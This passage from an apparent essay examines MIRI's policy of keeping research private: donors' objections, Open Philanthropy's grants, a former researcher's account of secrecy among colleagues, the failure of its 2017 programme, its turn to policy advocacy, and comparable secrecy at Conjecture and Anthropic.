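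The reviewer worried in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research and in the next that it was hiding its best work, which the commenter found funny. A donor who doesn't know which is true can reasonably worry about both, because donors would be wasting their money on poor research and the field would be missing out on good research.

They also disagreed about how much to trust MIRI's own reports. MIRI had told donors that its research went more slowly than expected in 2019. The reviewer gave this little weight because such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or promotional an organisation is. The commenter thought a disappointing report was more believable than a glowing one. This seems right, since MIRI was asking for money at the time. The commenter would have found it much harder to plan around MIRI without such reports, and wanted it to write up at least a few clear results. The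 commenter conceded that secrecy was bad for public discussion and recruitment.

A researcher whose work MIRI funded defended the policy differently, arguing that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone but should not disqualify it merely for having private work as well. The researcher compared private research to charity overheads. All else being equal, donors prefer charities that spend less on management, but a charity with high overheads may still do the most good per dollar.

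The principle is sound, but it would not have spared MIRI the reviewer's criticism, because MIRI published little for the money it spent. The same researcher made most of their own work public and avoided research that seemed likely to increase risk. Soares had adopted MIRI's privacy policy partly to stop researchers from avoiding such ideas.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

A participant in the same discussion pointed out that at least one outsider, Open Philanthropy, had checked MIRI's work and then given it a lot of money. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had limited its support to $500,000. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that the grantmaker was not convinced at the time that MIRI's approach was valuable compared with other research directions, and had difficulty judging the work's technical quality. Its 2017 grant was much larger. Two people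 in the discussion remembered the logical induction paper as the reason for the change.

If they remembered correctly, a sceptical funder had greatly increased its support after reading a published result, which seriously weakens the argument that outside checking had never mattered. The commenter who trusted MIRI's leaders accepted the example and gave it as a reason for MIRI to write up some clear results.

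Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI after MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. In February 2019, less than three months after Soares's announcement, it recommended another two-year grant, which reached $2,652,500 after a top-up that November. In 2020 it recommended $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) described this as its largest grant to date, and calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy over two years, including the remainder of the 2019 grant. That was roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

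Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same short explanation for both grants. It saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and a committee on support for effective altruism organisations had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy did not mention the nondisclosure policy in either explanation, or say whether anyone on the committee had seen the private research. Secrecy did not drive away MIRI's most important funder, but the grants are not evidence that the funder had checked the secret work and found it good, which is what the reviewer had wanted from a large donor.

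MIRI could therefore do without some small donors. The 2020 grant alone was about eight times what the 2018 fundraiser raised. MIRI said its new grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow. The reviewer had anticipated this in 2018, writing that an organisation whose major donors were insiders could decide it didn't need the small ones.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, later gave an account at odds with outsiders' assumption that MIRI's researchers could at least see one another's work. Her account, in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality), concerns the early period of secrecy, before MIRI announced its policy in November 2018.

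Taylor wrote that in 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner and MIRI became very secretive. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also met resistance when she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that seriously discussing the question could bring AI closer.

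The rule against asking about colleagues' projects fits badly with Soares's 2018 argument that researchers think better if they can share ideas with each other before worrying about safety, because it gives them fewer chances to do so. Taylor left before the announcement, so she could not say whether the rule continued under the official policy. Kwa's experience on Soares's project in 2022 suggests that some secrecy between colleagues continued.

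In the discussion that followed, Taylor accepted that some secrecy between co-workers could be reasonable, including about the content of secret projects. But she argued that this rule hid only who was working on one, and nobody could work out an AI insight from that. She said MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without describing it. Because the rule served its stated purpose so poorly, she suspected another motive, such as controlling researchers by isolating them from each other.

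Defenders of the rule made two main arguments. The first was that plenty of mainstream organisations are just as secretive. Taylor answered that many mainstream organisations work against their own missions, and gave the handling of Covid-19 as an example. Another commenter objected, fairly, that a poor response to a pandemic is weak evidence about whether secrecy works. The second argument was that many researchers seemed to prefer the rule because staying quiet about everything is easier than keeping track of what you may say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

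Taylor's criticism of the design is persuasive, since her alternative would have protected the content of the projects almost as well. Her inference about motive is much weaker, because organisations often adopt clumsy rules without wanting to dominate anyone, especially when they are in a hurry, as she says MIRI was.

Soares replied to Taylor's first post that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them but had misunderstood some of their conversations. His example was about a possible plan for using advanced AI safely, and he did not dispute her description of the rule. He was more critical of her second post that December, writing that many of her claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He corrected only passages that cited him personally.

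Commenters on the second post described another effect of the secrecy. They said people they respected had become convinced that the world would end very soon, and had made it extremely difficult for others to check their work. Staff who doubted those forecasts had much the same difficulty as donors, but also had to plan their own research around the forecasts.

Taylor believed that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and that its private research was not as good as its earlier public work. She admitted that disillusionment might have led her to exaggerate the change. She had also left MIRI in 2017, so she could judge the later private research only from the outside.

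## What became of the private research and of the policy?

In December 2019, Soares still believed in the 2017 research programme, the search for ways to build AI systems that people could understand from the start. He told donors in MIRI's fundraising post that month that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at a difficulty for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly.

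This was the deconfusion MIRI had promised, but Soares had expected "more exciting results sooner" and was disappointed to have spent so much of the year sorting out his own thinking. He pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and he still expected some on the core problems of alignment "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021 and to spend $6.4 million to $7.4 million in 2020.

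This report gave donors little basis for judging the research. Researchers can feel less confused every week and still be pursuing the wrong approach. Soares gave only one example, about order theory, and did not say which problems it had helped with.

### "Largely failed"

In its December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as writing that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

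The cause matters to anyone considering similar research. If MIRI had executed a good idea badly, another group could reasonably try again, but a flaw in the theory would be a reason not to. Outsiders couldn't investigate the cause because MIRI had kept the technical details private. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought correcting mistakes in their approach might rescue the projects, which suggests they didn't mainly blame the theory.

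Soares also thought the work was too slow. Alignment researchers had to finish before somebody built AGI, so he thought it better to abandon a project that was too slow and look for one that could influence the first AGI systems. He had no obvious project to replace it. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups, and did not expect their next projects to resemble the work popular elsewhere.

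The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. They found this surprisingly helpful. Feedback came faster, they concentrated more on experiments that could settle important disagreements, and they changed direction more often. MIRI described leaving the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. Soares had argued in 2018 that isolation helps researchers focus, and it seems to have helped them recognise that they should end the programme.

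MIRI then reorganised the staff who had worked on the programme. Some left because their skills no longer suited MIRI's plans, some tried to rescue parts of the research, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI was considering whether to support a wider mix of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or reuse some of the programme's theories in a different form.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, the top of its forecast range, mostly because it was relocating staff and taking precautions against Covid-19. By December it had received about $6.4 million that year, mostly from Open Philanthropy, with another $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it had enough support for the time being and preferred to wait until it had firmer plans to present to donors.

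### What MIRI published in 2020

Most of MIRI's other research was also private by default, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. It considered two public projects the most interesting of the year, and both continued the themes of Agent Foundations.

Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The usual model starts with a persistent agent and environment that exchange inputs and outputs through a stable channel. Garrabrant instead made the boundary depend on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation. He particularly wanted to use this to define a subagent, an agent that forms part of a larger one.

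"Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when all of your hypotheses may be wrong. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and usually assumes that one of them is true. An agent much smaller than the world it inhabits can't rely on that assumption, because it may be unable to represent the true hypothesis.

Hubinger, whose research was exempt from the policy, published a comparison of 11 leading proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI therefore had much more public work than in 2018, when the anonymous reviewer found "essentially nothing". But the new publications came from smaller projects, and the programme that had been MIRI's largest focus produced no comparable public write-up.

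### From research to public persuasion

According to Bourgon's January 2024 strategy update, MIRI continued to support the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, along with Agent Foundations. Staff spent the rest of their time looking for better plans, talking to others working on AI risk, and writing up their general views. They also helped set up a shared workspace for other safety organisations, including Redwood Research. MIRI's annual spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 (MIRI, 2024).

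The search for a better technical plan went badly. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he could not see how hard work alone would fix it. MIRI came to think that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction.

In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, wrote that the aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to later shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field.

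MIRI had previously thought that even a difficult technical solution was more likely than such an agreement. It changed its mind partly because its hopes for alignment research had fallen, and partly because the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

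In a footnote to the update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new emphasis, arguing that in the medium to long term the organization would contribute more through research than through communications. She wanted it to do more technical work in support of regulation, such as research on safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from seeking major regulation within one to three years.

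The new strategy required MIRI to be more open about some subjects. The 2024 update includes a staff poll on when AGI would arrive. Taylor had met resistance to publishing this kind of forecast in 2017. Among MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. However, publishing such forecasts is very different from publishing technical ideas about how to build AGI.

### Did MIRI release the work or end the policy?

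Bourgon's update, MIRI's 2024 funding update and the fundraising post by MIRI (2025) do not announce a release of the private results or an end to the policy. Some of the ideas may have become public in another form, since MIRI had considered reusing them, but outsiders would have no way to recognise them.

In 2022, Soares was still restricting what Kwa's team could share. In a discussion under the 2025 fundraising post, a MIRI employee mentioned that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" and did not suggest that the policy had ended. It probably still exists, but it covers much less of MIRI's work because MIRI now supports only a small amount of in-house alignment research.

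Most of MIRI's recent work is meant to reach as many people as possible. In the autumn of 2026, its updates included a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance and the launch of AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. MIRI was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares.

### The fundraiser of 2025

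Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and lower spending on research allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. When it held one in December 2025, it asked for $6 million, five times the higher of its 2018 targets. MIRI had previously set its target to cover the next year's spending, but now it wanted two years of spending in reserve. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it needed another $6 million to reach the $16 million it wanted.

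The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million one for one. Donors gave $1,802,437, which secured the full match and brought the total to $3,402,437, or about 57% of the target. Donations were slow at first, but more than 70% of the donors' money arrived on or after Christmas Day. About 350 people gave, almost the same number as in 2018, though 195 were new. The total was the highest of any MIRI fundraiser, but without the matching grant it would not have passed the $2.5 million raised in 2017.

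In June 2026 MIRI reported that an anonymous donor had contacted it in January and given the $2.9 million needed to reach the fundraiser's goal. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, then gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

The 2025 result is poor evidence of how donors felt about secrecy, because MIRI was mainly asking them to fund public communication and policy work. Some potential donors still wanted to know what had happened to earlier donors' money.

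On the EA Forum, a commenter asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and budgets from the past several years. The commenter thought that withholding most of its work might be reasonable if MIRI was asking large private donors for money, but was a poor strategy for raising substantial sums from the public. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested that MIRI at least give the hours spent, the general type of project, and whether the work was still running. This was a modest request, because a total of working hours seems unlikely to help anyone build AGI.

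The employee, who was not speaking for MIRI as a whole, replied that fear of speeding up AI explained less of MIRI's silence than the commenter assumed. That fear was why MIRI kept research private by default, but it didn't explain the lack of complete lists of outputs and costs. MIRI wanted to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. It was looking for donors who would accept this, and the employee thought that donors who wanted to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

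The commenter replied that other organisations with flexible plans, such as the Clean Air Task Force, still had to show funders which projects had worked and how they could tell. The employee then cited Agent Foundations and the 2025 book as clear successes. The employee also described a research push of "2020/2021", an ambitious project in which many people pursued a speculative idea, as the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing.

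The description fits the 2017 programme, but those dates don't, because the programme was MIRI's main focus from 2017 to 2020. MIRI's account of 2021 and 2022 mentions no other large research push, only some exploration of other ideas, and MIRI was already scaling back by then. Its team was at its largest in 2020, so the employee was most likely thinking of the programme's peak and aftermath. But the employee did not name the programme and could have meant a later or smaller project, so the remark is weak support for Soares's verdict on the 2017 work.

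The employee also believed that MIRI was "pretty calibrated" about its projects, meaning, for instance, that about 30% of the projects it gives a 30% chance of working out do succeed. Outsiders can't check this without a record of the estimates. In 2019 Soares publicly predicted more exciting results before too long, and a year later he gave up on the programme as his main project. That wrong forecast is a reason to ask for MIRI's other forecasts, though it doesn't show poor calibration by itself.

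### Withholding research elsewhere

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, published a much more detailed policy than MIRI's for information that could speed up progress towards AGI. It classed projects as secret (open only to listed individuals), private (open to certain groups) or public. Conjecture restricted access among its own staff because secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. If 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. One coordinator had access to every secret and private project, and a private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture would immediately dismiss anyone who intentionally leaked information, including senior leaders. Staff could generally tell colleagues that they had a secret project as long as they did not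 describe it. Taylor thought MIRI should have used this arrangement.

AI companies also give safety reasons for withholding evidence about their own progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, drew on the AI company Anthropic's internal data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". MIRI had feared much the same thing, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the evidence private, because it competes with those developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether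 its findings depended on them, so readers knew that an outsider had examined the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version.
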